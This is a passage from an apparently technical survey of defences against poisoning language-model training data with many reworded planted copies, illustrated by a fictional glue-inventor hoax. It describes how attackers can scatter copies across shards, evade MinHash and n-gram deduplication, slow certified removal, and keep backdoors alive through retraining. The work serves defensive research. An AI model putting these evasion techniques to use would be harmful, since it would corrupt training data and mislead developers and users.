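In *Datamodels*, Ilyas and colleagues (2022) instead studied groups of training images from the start. They trained up to 300,000 image classifiers on random subsets of the training data. For each test image, they fitted a linear formula that predicts how strongly a classifier will favour the correct label, given which training images it saw. They used the formula to estimate the image's data support, the smallest set of training images whose removal makes retrained models misclassify the test image on average. They checked estimates by removing the estimated set and retraining.

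For about half of 300 CIFAR-10 test images, the estimated support was 250 training images or fewer, which is at most 0.5% of the training set. For a fifth of them, it was under 40. These are upper limits, because the search may have missed a smaller set that would also work. The best of the other methods tested, which included influence scores, had to remove more than 600 training images per test image to flip the same fifth. Mislabelling took fewer changes than removal. For half of the test images, mislabelling 35 chosen training images was enough to flip the prediction.

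In these terms, planted redundancy gives a claim a large data support. With N copies and a dose of d, the developer has to remove N − d + 1 copies, which is 8 in the example above and 251 in the Varnholt case.

The size of the random subsets determines whether the method of Ilyas and colleagues would find such copies. With ten copies, a dose of three and subsets of half the data, a given copy makes the difference only in subsets that contain exactly two of the other nine. These are about 7% of subsets, so the formula would give the copy a small but visible weight. With 300 copies and a dose of 50, a random half contains about 150 copies and almost never as few as 50, so every copy would get a weight of zero. Subsets of a sixth of the data would reveal them, but a developer who doesn't know N or d would have to try many sizes. Ilyas and colleagues fit formulas for several sizes and found that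 each was better at some predictions than at others. Doing this for a language model would mean pretraining it thousands of times.

### Splitting the data and taking a vote

A defender who cannot find the copies can still try to limit their effect. Levine and Feizi divide the training set into separate shards and train one classifier on each. To classify a new input, they count the classifiers' votes and return the most popular label. A hash function, which is a fixed rule, assigns each example to a shard using only the example itself, so an attacker who adds a document changes one shard and at most one vote.

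This leads to a guarantee that holds whatever the planted documents contain. Suppose 1,000 shards vote 700 to 300 for the correct answer. Each corrupted shard can move one vote from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the 400-vote gap by two, so the answer cannot change if the attacker reaches fewer than 200 shards. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* points out that this guarantee also covers backdoors, provided the trigger would not have worked on a model trained on clean data.

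That 2023 paper also describes related methods. Bagging trains each classifier on its own random sample and gives a probabilistic guarantee. Finite aggregation, from *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022), reuses each example in several classifiers according to a fixed pattern, which strengthens the guarantee.

The attacker's best response is to scatter the planted documents across shards. If the hash function spreads 250 of them at random over 1,000 shards, they land in about 221 of the shards, and the guarantee no longer applies. But the hash function can be any fixed function of the example, so a developer who stores each page with its web address could assign pages to shards by site. If the 250 documents came from 20 sites, they would reach at most 20 shards, far fewer than 200.

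An attacker can respond by registering more sites, so the defender has to group sites by who controls them, which is harder to find out than their addresses. Grouping can also suppress legitimate text. If a whole encyclopedia is in one shard, only one of the 1,000 models learns its contents, and the others can outvote that model.

An attack that exceeds the limit of 200 shards can still fail, because the guarantee assumes the worst case, in which one document is enough to corrupt a shard. Most of the 221 affected shards would contain only one planted document, which is unlikely to implant a backdoor that 100 documents failed to implant. If models trained on small shards need the same number of planted documents, an attacker whose documents are spread at random might need about 250 in every shard, or 250,000 in all. Grouping by site hurts the defender here, because it concentrates the planted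 documents in a few shards, and models trained on those shards are more likely to learn the content.

The vote also works as a defence only if the models trained on clean shards agree on an answer, such as saying that they don't know. Those shards contain nothing about Varnholt, so their models might each guess a different inventor of waterproof glue. Twenty models trained on planted text could then win with 2% of the vote by all naming Varnholt.

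The guarantee can never exceed half the number of shards, so more shards allow a larger guarantee, but they also leave each classifier with less data. Levine and Feizi measured this trade-off on three image datasets. The last column shows how many added or deleted training images the guarantee covers for at least half of the test images.

| Training set | Shards | Accuracy of the vote | Changes covered |
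|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 60,000 handwritten digits | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 photographs | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 44.5% | none |
| GTSRB, 39,209 traffic signs | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |

Digits are easy enough to classify that models trained on about 20 images each, and individually right only half the time, reach 93.4% accuracy when they vote. On photographs, the method protects against very few changes to the training data and loses a lot of accuracy.

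Voting is harder still to apply to language models. To tolerate 250 corrupted shards, a developer needs at least 500 shards, and the models trained on them all have to agree. Dividing the 15 trillion tokens used for Llama 3 among 500 models gives each of them 30 billion, which suits a model of about 1.5 billion parameters under the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter. The developer would have 500 small models instead of one large one. They would also need a way to count votes on free text, where two answers can mean the same thing but share few words.

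### A possible limit on every defence

There may be no defence much better than voting. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) conjecture that if the best available method needs at least n clean examples to learn to answer a given question, then no training method can tolerate more than M/n poisoned examples in a training set of M, up to a constant factor.

Intuitively, a method needs at least n examples to learn the task, and if one example in n is poisoned, a typical sample of that size already contains a bad one. Voting comes within a constant factor of the limit if each shard holds about n examples, because the attacker then has to corrupt a fixed share of the M/n shards.

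Wang and colleagues prove the conjecture for three simplified problems. The one closest to isolated facts is instance memorization, in which the answer to each of q questions gives no clue to the others. A method needs about q random examples before they are likely to include a particular question, so n is about q. The conjecture then puts the limit at about M/q poisoned examples, which is also the average number of honest examples about each question. A fact therefore has about as much protection as it has honest sources, which is none for Varnholt and thousands for a famous chemist.

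The attacker in this setting is stronger than the one in the Varnholt case, because they know the distribution of the clean data and can delete examples as well as add them. This hardly changes the conclusion for an isolated fact, since an attacker who can only add text can already produce a tie by adding as many false statements as there are true ones.

If the conjecture is right, defenders can do better by finding methods that learn from less data. Wang and colleagues tried this by training the shard classifiers on both their original images and automatically altered versions. At similar accuracy, the number of poisoned images the vote could tolerate roughly doubled on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled on GTSRB.

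### What scattered copies cost a sharded model

Developers can use the same arrangement of shards to reduce the computation needed for deletion. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2019) introduced SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training, in which the developer trains a separate model on each shard and combines their predictions. Within a shard, the developer adds the data one slice at a time and saves the model before each new slice. To delete an example, the developer goes back to the last version saved before its slice was added and retrains only that shard's model from there. With S shards, a single deletion takes about 1/S of the computation of a full retraining, and slicing reduces that by at most another third on average.

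The result is exact, because the affected model never sees the deleted example. But the saving shrinks as the deletions spread out. If K examples fall at random into S equal shards, the expected number of shards that need retraining is

S × (1 − (1 − 1/S)ᴷ)

For 60 copies and 20 shards this is about 19, so the developer retrains 95% of the system to remove 60 documents. In their experiments, Bourtoule and colleagues found that the speed-up disappears once a batch has more than about three deletions per shard, and 60 deletions across 20 shards is three per shard. The 250 Varnholt pages that investigators found would almost certainly reach all 20 shards.

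Grouping by site helps again, because if the 60 copies came from three sites, the developer would retrain at most three models. Bourtoule and colleagues recommend uniform shards when nobody knows which examples will have to be deleted, and show that better information about likely deletions reduces retraining time. A developer could therefore put the sources it trusts least into the same few shards.

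Using more shards saves time but lowers accuracy, as it does in voting. Beyond 20 shards, accuracy fell by more than 5 percentage points even on simple tasks. On ImageNet, a set of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, the share of images with the correct label among the top five guesses fell from 92.9% by an average of 16 points when the models voted. Averaging their predicted probabilities instead reduced the loss to about 12 points.

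### Certified removal and an attack on its running time

Certified removal replaces most of the retraining that exact deletion requires with a quick adjustment to the weights, and proves that the difference is hard to detect. The definition comes from a 2020 paper by Guo and colleagues. For every set T of possible models, it requires

P(adjusted model in T) ≤ e^ε · P(retrained model in T) + δ

and the same with the two models exchanged. If ε and δ are small, even someone who inspects the weights can hardly tell whether the developer adjusted the model or retrained it without the deleted example.

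Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld (2022), in *Hard to Forget*, explain how this works for linear models such as logistic regression. The developer adds a random term to the training objective so that the weights contain some noise. To delete an example, the developer adjusts the weights by an amount calculated from an influence function. Each adjustment leaves a small error, and the algorithm keeps a running upper bound on the total error. The guarantee holds as long as the noise is large enough to hide that error. When the bound passes a set limit, the algorithm retrains from scratch and resets the bound. In experiments by Guo and colleagues, an adjustment was about a thousand times faster than retraining.

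An attacker can make the error grow faster. In experiments by Marchant and colleagues, the attacker controls some users' training data, alters it slightly so that each deletion will leave an unusually large error, and then asks the developer to delete it. The altered data hardly changes the model's accuracy. On images of the digits 3 and 8, the developer could normally process 132 deletions before having to retrain, but only 8 under attack. Across four datasets, the number fell by 67% to 94%, and in some settings the first deletion request triggered retraining. On the two digit datasets where the researchers compared them, an attacker who had only similar data did almost as well as one who could see the developer's data.

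The survey by Liu and colleagues lists making unlearning take more computation among the goals of attackers. Someone who plants redundant text could pursue this goal as well, since the pages the defender misses would keep the content in the model and the pages the defender finds would use up the error allowance. Nobody seems to have tried combining the two attacks. Even without the combination, certified removal, like retraining, leaves the effect of every undiscovered copy in place.

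### Differential privacy and groups of documents

Differential privacy limits the influence of every training example in advance, whether or not anyone ever asks to delete it. The definition looks like that of certified removal, but compares training on a dataset D with training on D′, which differs from D in one example:

P(model from D in T) ≤ e^ε · P(model from D′ in T) + δ

In practice, the training program caps the size of each example's gradient and adds random noise to their sum. A single planted document can then change the model very little, even if the defender never finds it.

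The guarantee weakens from ε to kε for k planted documents. Each document added to the clean dataset can multiply the probability of an outcome by up to e^ε, so adding k of them can multiply it by up to e^(kε). The δ term also grows.

Suppose ε is 2, and a model trained on clean data has a one in a million chance of crediting Varnholt with the glue. Ignoring the δ term, one planted page can raise that chance to at most about seven in a million, and six pages can raise it to at most about 16%. With seven pages, the limit exceeds 100%, so the guarantee no longer rules anything out, though the pages might still fail. To get the same protection against 250 pages that an ε of 2 gives against one, the developer would have to lower ε to 0.008, which requires far more noise.

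Bourtoule and colleagues also explain why differential privacy cannot replace deletion. An example keeps some influence on the model unless ε is zero, and a model trained with ε at zero cannot learn from its training data.

### Guarantees at the scale of a language model

Differential privacy is the only one of these guarantees that researchers have achieved in the full pretraining of a language model of useful size. The voting results above come from image classifiers with at most 60,000 training examples. Researchers have applied SISA to ImageNet, and *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) still applies it to convolutional networks, a type of image model. Marchant and colleagues wrote in 2022 that certified removal "remains elusive" for deep neural networks.

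The language model is VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model that Google released in 2025. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) report a guarantee with ε of at most 2 and δ of about one in ten billion. It applies to sequences of 1,024 tokens, so a planted page longer than that counts as at least two examples. Repeated sequences also count separately, and the sampling procedure could include one document up to seven times. In the Varnholt example, that would be enough for a single planted page to exhaust the guarantee.

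Sinha and colleagues gave VaultGemma the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages and never saw it reproduce the next 50, even approximately. The passages were sampled from across the corpus, so the test provides little evidence about text that occurs hundreds of times. The protection also made the model much less capable. They compare it to non-private models from about five years earlier. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, it scored 11.2%, against 39.8% for Gemma 3, a non-private model of the same size.

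In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) tested how differentially private training affects the learning of facts. They trained GPT-2, a small older model, on invented facts such as the capitals of fictional places, making 15 passes over the data. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. With ε at 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass, or 900 times in all, for the model to learn it. With ε at 13 or below, the model learned none of the facts, even at 60 repetitions per pass.

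Differential privacy therefore raises the number of copies a model needs to learn any fact, planted or not. Ramesh and colleagues had VaultGemma write articles on scientific subjects and found that Wikipedia supported 39.5% of its claims, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3. VaultGemma still learned many facts at an ε of 2, although GPT-2 learned nothing at a much higher ε. This is probably because VaultGemma's corpus repeats common facts far more often and each training step averages the noise over about half a million sequences. VaultGemma would probably also learn a planted claim that recurred as often as those facts.

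## Deleting matching text and retraining from scratch

Most developers of language models work without any of these guarantees. To remove something from the training data, they search for text that matches what they have already found, delete the matches and, if they can afford it, retrain. A retrained model learns nothing from the deleted pages. The search is weaker because the usual rules for deciding whether two texts are copies compare their wording, which the attacker has varied on purpose.

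### How developers find copies

The strictest rule matches only identical runs of text. A program can find these with a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there, so repeated passages end up next to each other. Lee and colleagues used this method to remove repeated runs of at least 50 tokens.

A looser rule compares n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens. The usual measure is Jaccard similarity, the number of n-grams that two texts share divided by the number of different n-grams in the two texts together:

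J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

These two sentences state the same fact:

- Reid Perry has Richard Perry as his father
- The father of Reid Perry is Richard Perry

Each sentence contains six three-word sequences, and none appear in both, so their three-word overlap is 0. They share two of their 12 different two-word sequences, "Reid Perry" and "Richard Perry", for an overlap of 0.17. They share four of their ten different words, "Reid", "Perry", "Richard" and "father", for an overlap of 0.4.

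Computing J for every pair of documents in a web corpus would take far too long, so developers estimate it with MinHash. MinHash cuts each document into short overlapping pieces, called shingles, puts all possible shingles in a random order, and records which of the document's shingles comes first. The chance that two documents have the same first shingle equals their Jaccard similarity. Repeating this with many random orders gives each document a list of first shingles, called its signature, and the share of positions at which two signatures match estimates J.

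*Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025), which describes a multilingual training corpus, uses signatures of 112 positions, divided into 14 bands of eight. The program compares two documents only if they agree on every position in at least one band, which happens with probability

1 − (1 − J⁸)¹⁴

The chance that the program compares two documents is 92% if their similarity is 0.8, under 1% at 0.4, and zero at 0. It treats a pair it has compared as duplicates if their estimated similarity is above 0.8. Its shingles are strings of five characters, so rewording lowers the similarity slightly less than it would with whole words. The Perry sentences share 18 of 50 of these strings, a similarity of 0.36, so the program would almost certainly not compare them, and would keep both if it did.

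These methods are still standard. The pipeline in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) removes exact copies, uses MinHash to propose near-duplicates, and then checks most of these pairs by edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other. The last step can only reject pairs, so it cannot recover a paraphrase that MinHash missed. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes searching the training data for leaked test questions by looking for shared runs of eight tokens. The report states that this search will not find paraphrased or translated questions.

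Whole-document comparison also misses short copies inside long pages. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes a corpus of pre-1918 Polish texts from which near-duplicates had been removed with MinHash. In a sample of 2,944 of the remaining documents, about 6% still had at least half of their text elsewhere in the corpus.

### Why a looser threshold catches innocent text

A developer could catch the Perry paraphrase by comparing single words and lowering the threshold to 0.4, but this filter would also catch many sentences about other people's fathers. For example, "The father of Anna Cole is Peter Cole" has the same single-word overlap of 0.4 with the second Perry sentence, because both contain "the", "father", "of" and "is".

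Longer sequences don't solve the problem. "Reid Perry has Richard Perry as his lawyer" states a different fact from the first Perry sentence, but the two share five of their seven distinct three-word sequences, an overlap of 0.71. The true paraphrase has an overlap of 0. No threshold on this measure can delete the paraphrase and keep the sentence about the lawyer.

The harm from a false match depends on why the developer is searching. In ordinary deduplication, the developer keeps one document from each group and loses little if two similar pages were not copies. The Beam pipeline accepts some false matches for speed and recall. A developer removing a false claim about a famous chemist wants to delete every match, so each false match may mean losing a genuine page that contradicts the claim.

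### Retraining without the matching text

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, measured what remains after text is deleted by string matching. (This is a different team from Liu, Ye and colleagues, who wrote the survey.) They pretrained four models, the largest with 2.8 billion parameters, on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web text. They then gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and recorded each time it produced the next 25 exactly. The smallest model did this for about 77,000 documents and the largest for about 176,000.

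Next, they removed these 50-token sequences from the corpus and retrained each model from scratch. The weakest filter deleted only exact matches of all 50 tokens. Stronger filters deleted any 50-token stretch of the corpus that shared a run of 20, 10 or 5 tokens with one of the sequences. The results for the 1.6-billion-parameter model were:

| Shared run that led to deletion | Tokens kept in the corpus | Sequences the retrained model still completed |
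|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens (exact match) | 99.95% | 40.1% |
| 20 tokens | 99.4% | 8.0% |
| 10 tokens | 98.4% | 2.6% |
| 5 tokens | 69.1% | 1.1% |

The other models gave similar results, although the smallest still completed 48% of the sequences after exact filtering. Among the larger models, size made little difference.

To find out why, Liu and colleagues took two surviving sequences from each of the three weaker filters, searched the corpus for similar text, and found near-duplicates of all six. One sequence quoted the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution, which other pages quoted with small differences in wording or punctuation. Others were website templates that differed only in a name or a date. The text that survived the five-token filter was mostly sequences such as alphabetical lists, times tables and counting. A model can continue these by following the pattern, so the last 1% is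 poor evidence of hidden copies.

In the table, moving from the ten-token filter to the five-token filter removed 29% of the corpus but reduced the share of sequences that survived by only 1.5 percentage points. Even the five-token filter would probably miss the Perry paraphrase, because the two sentences never share more than two words in a row. It might do better on a rare name, since a tokenizer could split "Ilse Varnholt" into five tokens, and the filter would then amount to a search for her name.

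This is the most direct evidence that a language model can still recite text after a developer deletes the known copies and retrains. It doesn't mean that 40% of planted claims would survive, because Liu and colleagues tested only sequences that the first model could already recite, which probably had many copies. The copies also occurred naturally, and most of those they examined kept much of the original wording. An attacker's rewordings would be harder to find, but each would help a model less in reciting any one sentence.

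### Completing a text the model never saw intact

In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues made the near-copies themselves. They chose texts of about 250 tokens that were too recent for the models to have seen, including part of a newspaper article and a company blog post. For each text, they produced as many as 2,000 altered versions that kept some information about the original but contained no run of n tokens from it. They then fine-tuned Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models, with 0.5 billion to 9 billion parameters, on these versions.

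Many of the models could then complete the original almost or exactly word for word. Success depended on how the researchers had altered the text, and one method mostly failed. Larger models generally did better, and some needed only a few training steps. An n-gram search of the fine-tuning data would not have found the text.

The experiment shows that a model can combine partial copies into a whole, but the setting made the attack easy. Fine-tuning concentrated the altered versions in a small dataset, whereas pretraining would scatter them among billions of other documents. Many of the versions also looked like damaged text, which ordinary quality filters might discard. Liu and colleagues say they failed to produce the effect with natural text. Someone planting a hoax has a different task, since the model needs to learn the claim rather than any particular 250 tokens.

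### When the request names only some of the copies

Ye and colleagues studied the same gap with an attacker who asks the owner to delete only the copies that the attacker added. As described earlier, a trigger in both the originals and the copies survived retraining on CIFAR-10. It worked just as often, 99.96% of the time, after retraining on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Methods that edit the existing model did no better. Fisher forgetting, which adds noise to the weights, left the trigger working 99.98% of the time. Fine-tuning the model on wrong labels for the deleted images cut the trigger's success on the deleted copies to 1.1%, but the model then classified only 11.8% of new images correctly, barely better than guessing among ten categories.

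Tests without a trigger gave less consistent results. Most of the requests covered 600 images. With 2,000 images on CIFAR-10, the retrained model correctly classified 67.8% of the deleted images and 68.0% of unseen images, which would have given an accuser no evidence. On SVHN, accuracy on the deleted images rose from 84.8% to 90.3% after retraining, which suggests that chance differences between training runs can be as large as the effect an accuser would cite.

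Ye and colleagues also tried to catch the altered copies with a deduplication program that ran each image through a standard image classifier and compared the classifier's internal features instead of the pixels. The program caught about half of the copies. The owner then deleted the requested images, along with the originals that matched the copies the program had caught, and retrained. The new model classified 75.9% of the deleted images correctly, compared with 68.8% of unseen images. With a perfect detector, the figures were 69.5% and 67.7%, so deleting every original removed about three quarters of the difference.

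This comparison supports the view that retraining worked and that the request named the wrong data. *Bounding Retraining Equivalence and the Deletion Floor in Materials Machine Unlearning* (2026) also treats removing a record's influence and removing the associated knowledge as separate goals. *Forgetting Similar Samples* (2026) argues instead that unlearning should also reduce the influence of similar samples, because privacy law requires complete removal.

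The second position is reasonable when all the copies concern the person making the request. If 300 pages reveal someone's medical history, deleting the 250 they listed leaves 50 that still reveal it. But if every request covered everything similar, an attacker could copy a genuine article, ask the developer to delete the copy, and have the original deleted too. Ye and colleagues found a version of this problem with software agents trained in simulated environments. The attacker wanted the agent to perform badly in another person's environment, and an owner who unlearned both the copy and the original helped the attacker do that.

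The Varnholt developer doesn't face this conflict, since there are no genuine pages about her to protect.

Ye and colleagues ran all their main demonstrations on image classifiers. They also tested federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model, using photographs, handwritten digits and faces, but they tested no language models. Their detection rate of one half therefore applies to images altered to fool that kind of detector, and is weak evidence of how many paraphrases a text search would catch.

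### Invented facts as watermarks

The published experiments closest to the Varnholt pages are about helping people protect their own writing. *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (Cui, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes that copyright owners add invented facts to their web pages where human readers won't see them. If a model later knows those facts, the owner has evidence that its developer trained on the pages. The main example is Heritage Pie, an invented Argentine dish made with pheasant, okra and papaya.

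They wrote 25 different texts about the pie, each 100 tokens long, and added them to 10 million tokens of web text. For comparison, they also tested 25 identical passages and ten copies of a random string. They then applied three filters:

- The exact filter removed long passages that appeared more than once. It caught about half of the identical passages but none of the pie texts, whose longest shared phrase was "The Heritage Pie is a".
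- The fuzzy filter removed documents with an edit similarity above 0.8. The most similar pair of pie texts reached 0.48.
- The third filter, designed to catch watermarks, looked for short sequences that were unusually frequent or unusually easy or hard for a language model to predict. It picked out the random strings and the identical passages, but the pie texts looked like ordinary writing.

The pie texts passed all three. The fuzzy filter also missed the identical passages because they were inside longer documents that otherwise had little in common, with a highest edit similarity of 0.63. A planted paragraph can therefore get past a whole-document filter without rewording if the text around it is different.

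Passing these filters is only limited evidence that the texts are hard to find. Deduplication has to find copies without knowing their subject, but a developer who had heard of Heritage Pie, for example by finding one hoax page, could presumably have found most or all of the texts by searching for that name. Cui and colleagues also didn't test a filter that compares meaning.

Separate experiments tested whether models learned the invented facts. They compared the probability a model gave to the planted statement about the pie with the probabilities it gave to 1,000 altered versions, such as one that places the pie in France. With at least 256 texts, a 160-million-parameter model trained on 100 million tokens clearly favoured the planted statement at every text length tested. More varied wording weakened the effect when there were few texts but made little difference when there were many.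 Enlarging the corpus to as much as a billion tokens also weakened the effect.

The facts also lasted through some later training. Cui and colleagues took a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model that had already trained on 2.5 trillion tokens and continued its training on another 100 million tokens plus 1,000 pie texts. They then trained it to answer trivia questions. Afterwards, it gave the planted answer to 76.5% of questions about the pie. Such persistence would help both copyright owners and hoaxers, but the 1,000 texts were concentrated at the end of training, so the model had little further training in which to forget them. A hoax scattered through the whole corpus would be less likely to last.

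### Matching by meaning

A filter can compare the meanings of texts using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network produces, one list per text. Texts with similar meanings tend to get similar embeddings. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings, treated as vectors, point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated.

Some recent projects use embeddings because MinHash misses paraphrases. *DecomposeRL* (2026), which trains models to check factual claims, first removes near-duplicates with MinHash, then claims whose cosine similarity to an earlier one is at least 0.70. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) uses embeddings to find reworded copies of mathematical problems. To save memory, it compares problems only within overlapping chunks of 5,000, so it may never compare two rewordings in distant chunks.

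If deduplication by meaning put all 300 Varnholt pages in one group, it would keep only one of them, and the developer wouldn't need to know that the claim was false. But it could also remove honest pages on the same subject. *ManufactuBERT* (2025) reports that MinHash followed by SemDeDup, which compares embeddings, removed about 80% of a collection of web pages about manufacturing. The resulting model still performed well, so much of that text was probably redundant. But a developer who wants honest pages to outweigh a false claim would not want to lose 80% of them.

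Methods that match similar words can also confuse a statement with its opposite. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) describes a search engine that accepts words with related meanings. Its results for the German for "I love books, but" include a passage that says "I hate books". A search for a hoax could similarly return pages that debunk it, and somebody would have to separate those from the pages that repeat it.

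The strongest current evidence on paraphrases comes from Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. They searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for semantic duplicates of test questions, meaning texts that pose the same task in other words or supply the idea needed to solve it. They embedded all of the model's post-training data and a 1% sample of its pretraining data. For two sets of programming problems, they took the closest matches to each question and had a language model judge which were real duplicates.

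They ran the confirmed duplicates through the filters that several developers have published. These are the shares that each filter removed:

| Filter | CodeForces (competition problems) | MBPP (short Python tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's 50-character match | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| GPT-3's 13-word match | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3's full pipeline | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's full pipeline | 0.78% | 0.04% |
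| MinHash with 13-word match | 0.09% | 0.00% |
| All tested filters together | 10.87% | 0.57% |

With a recall of 11% or less, deletion would fail against planted redundancy, since at least 267 of the 300 Varnholt pages would survive. The comparison is unfair to text matching, though, because many of these duplicates differ more from the original than an ordinary paraphrase does. Two programs can solve the same problem with hardly a word in common, while pages about Varnholt must at least identify her and the glue.

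*SoftMatcha 2* tested ordinary paraphrases and found them much easier to trace. GPT-5.4 reworded 400 sentences from a collection of 10,000 web documents to avoid plagiarism, and the test measured how often a search ranked the source document first. A search for exact four-word sequences did so 65.5% of the time, compared with 82.8% for BM25, a common search method that gives more weight to rare words, and 85.8% for the best version of the paper's own method. A reworded sentence evidently keeps enough of the original to identify its source in most cases. But the test involved finding one source among 10,000 documents, whereas a developer removing a hoax from a training corpus has to find every copy among billions.

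A large developer could easily afford to search a whole pretraining corpus by embedding. Spiesberger and colleagues processed 260 gigabytes of text in about two days on eight H100 chips. That text included 1% of the pretraining data, so the whole corpus should take at most about a hundred times as much computing, or 1,600 chip-days.

Accuracy is the bigger problem. Among the closest matches, 60–85% of those with a cosine similarity above 0.8 were real duplicates. Below that, the share fell steeply, to almost none at the lowest similarities checked. As with word overlap, a developer must choose between missing rewordings and deleting innocent text, but embeddings offer a much better tradeoff. A language model can help by checking the candidates, and *SemHash-LLM* (2026) uses one for borderline pairs. When Spiesberger and colleagues compared their judge with their own labels, it identified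 at least 96% of equivalent or identical problems and wrongly flagged at most 5.5% of non-duplicate pairs. It did worse when the training text covered only part of a problem or a related version of it, missing 30.4% of such pairs for CodeForces and 16.5% for MBPP.

Those figures cover only the judge. The judge never saw texts that the embeddings had ranked too low, so nobody knows how many duplicates the first step missed. No published study appears to have measured the recall of such a search on rewordings that an attacker scattered through a pretraining corpus. Short claims in long pages could be especially hard to find. *ManufactuBERT*, for example, splits long documents into chunks of 512 tokens and averages their embeddings. If one sentence in a long article about adhesives credited Varnholt with the glue, the average would mostly reflect the rest of the article. A developer looking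 for her would do better to compare passages one by one, but that requires storing and searching many more embeddings.

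## Filtering a whole subject out of the training data

A developer can also remove every document on a subject, such as virology, whether or not anyone suspects it, rather than searching for copies of a known text. This doesn't require a list of planted pages, and one might expect the filter to catch a paraphrase as easily as the original, because both cover the same subject.

Filtering out a whole subject means the model learns none of it. That may be acceptable for hazardous knowledge, which many developers want to keep out of their models anyway. But developers would not remove the history of chemistry just to remove Ilse Varnholt, and a backdoor that produces gibberish has no subject to filter. Subject filtering is therefore mainly a defence against planted text that teaches a capability.

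In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran one of the most detailed public tests of such filtering. They noted that several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful content out of their pretraining data, but that none had given precise details of what they removed or how they judged the result. The more recent *Beam Model Technical Report* describes automated filters for personal data and sexual content, and leaves detection tailored to individual harms for the future.

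### A keyword list, then a classifier

O'Brien and colleagues tried to prevent language models from learning biology that could help someone build a weapon. They tested the models on the biology questions in WMDP, which cover related but less dangerous knowledge.

Their pipeline has two stages. For the first, they took 15,231 scientific papers on the subject and had a language model extract technical terms that rarely occur in ordinary text. They kept the 6,178 terms that were fairly specific to these papers. A program then checks every document in the corpus for these terms and keeps any document that contains fewer than two.

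Documents with two or more go to the second stage, a small neural network trained on about 198,000 labelled documents to estimate the probability that a text is about the subject. The program deletes a document if the estimate for any part of it exceeds a threshold. O'Brien and colleagues set the threshold at about 1%, so the program keeps one of these documents only if the network rates every part as almost certainly not about the subject.

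Their strong filter doesn't use the classifier at all. It deletes every document with two or more listed terms, which removed 8.42% of the pretraining corpus, or about 35 million of 410 million documents. The weak filter does the same during pretraining but adds the classifier in a shorter final stage, when the model trains on selected high-quality text. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with these results:

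| Filter | Removed in pretraining | Removed in final stage | WMDP, all four answers shown | WMDP, each answer scored separately | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong | 8.42% | 9.36% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak | 8.42% | 4.96% | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

Guessing would score 25% on either version of WMDP. The filtered models do no better than that when they judge each answer separately, but they score well above it when they see all four answers together, which may be because the answers themselves contain hints. For 32% of the original questions, three other language models all picked the right answer without seeing the question. O'Brien and colleagues left those questions out of the version that shows all four answers, though subtler hints probably remain.

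The researchers then tried to teach the models the subject by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of papers about it. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning for more than ten times as long as models protected only by methods applied after pretraining.

This suggests that restoring a whole subject takes a large amount of text. The models were fine-tuned on 24,453 papers, including ones behind the test questions, and went through all of them twice. If restoring the subject is difficult even with that much concentrated text, a few hundred planted documents that slip past a filter probably can't do it either. They might still teach one procedure or a handful of facts, especially if the attacker wrote them to be easy to learn from.

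Filtering may also work for only some kinds of content. O'Brien and colleagues expect it to suppress precise knowledge that comes from a small share of documents, but not general tendencies such as toxicity. In earlier work by other teams, filtering out toxic text sometimes produced models that were easier to manipulate.

### What the 98% recall figure measures

On a test set, the keyword list alone flagged 98.21% of the documents on the subject (its recall), and 44.02% of the documents it flagged were on the subject (its precision). *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) attributes these figures to the classifier, but the appendix of *Deep Ignorance* gives them for the list.

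Both figures depend heavily on what was in the test set. It included 10,809 documents on the subject, of which 2,444 were scientific papers, 7,338 were versions of papers that a language model had rewritten as lectures, exams or articles, and 1,027 were web pages. All the web pages in the set, including the harmless ones, came from a sample that the keyword list had already flagged. The list therefore could not miss any web pages on the subject, and every harmless page was a false positive. The list's recall on web pages that discuss the subject without using the listed terms is unknown. Without web pages, recall was 98.02% and precision was 58.28%.

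The rewritten papers are better evidence. They made up three quarters of the remaining documents on the subject, and the list still caught nearly everything. Ordinary rewording evidently leaves enough technical terms for a subject filter to catch many paraphrases that share no long run of words with the original. But an attacker would have reason to avoid those terms, and the language model's rewrites were not designed to do that.

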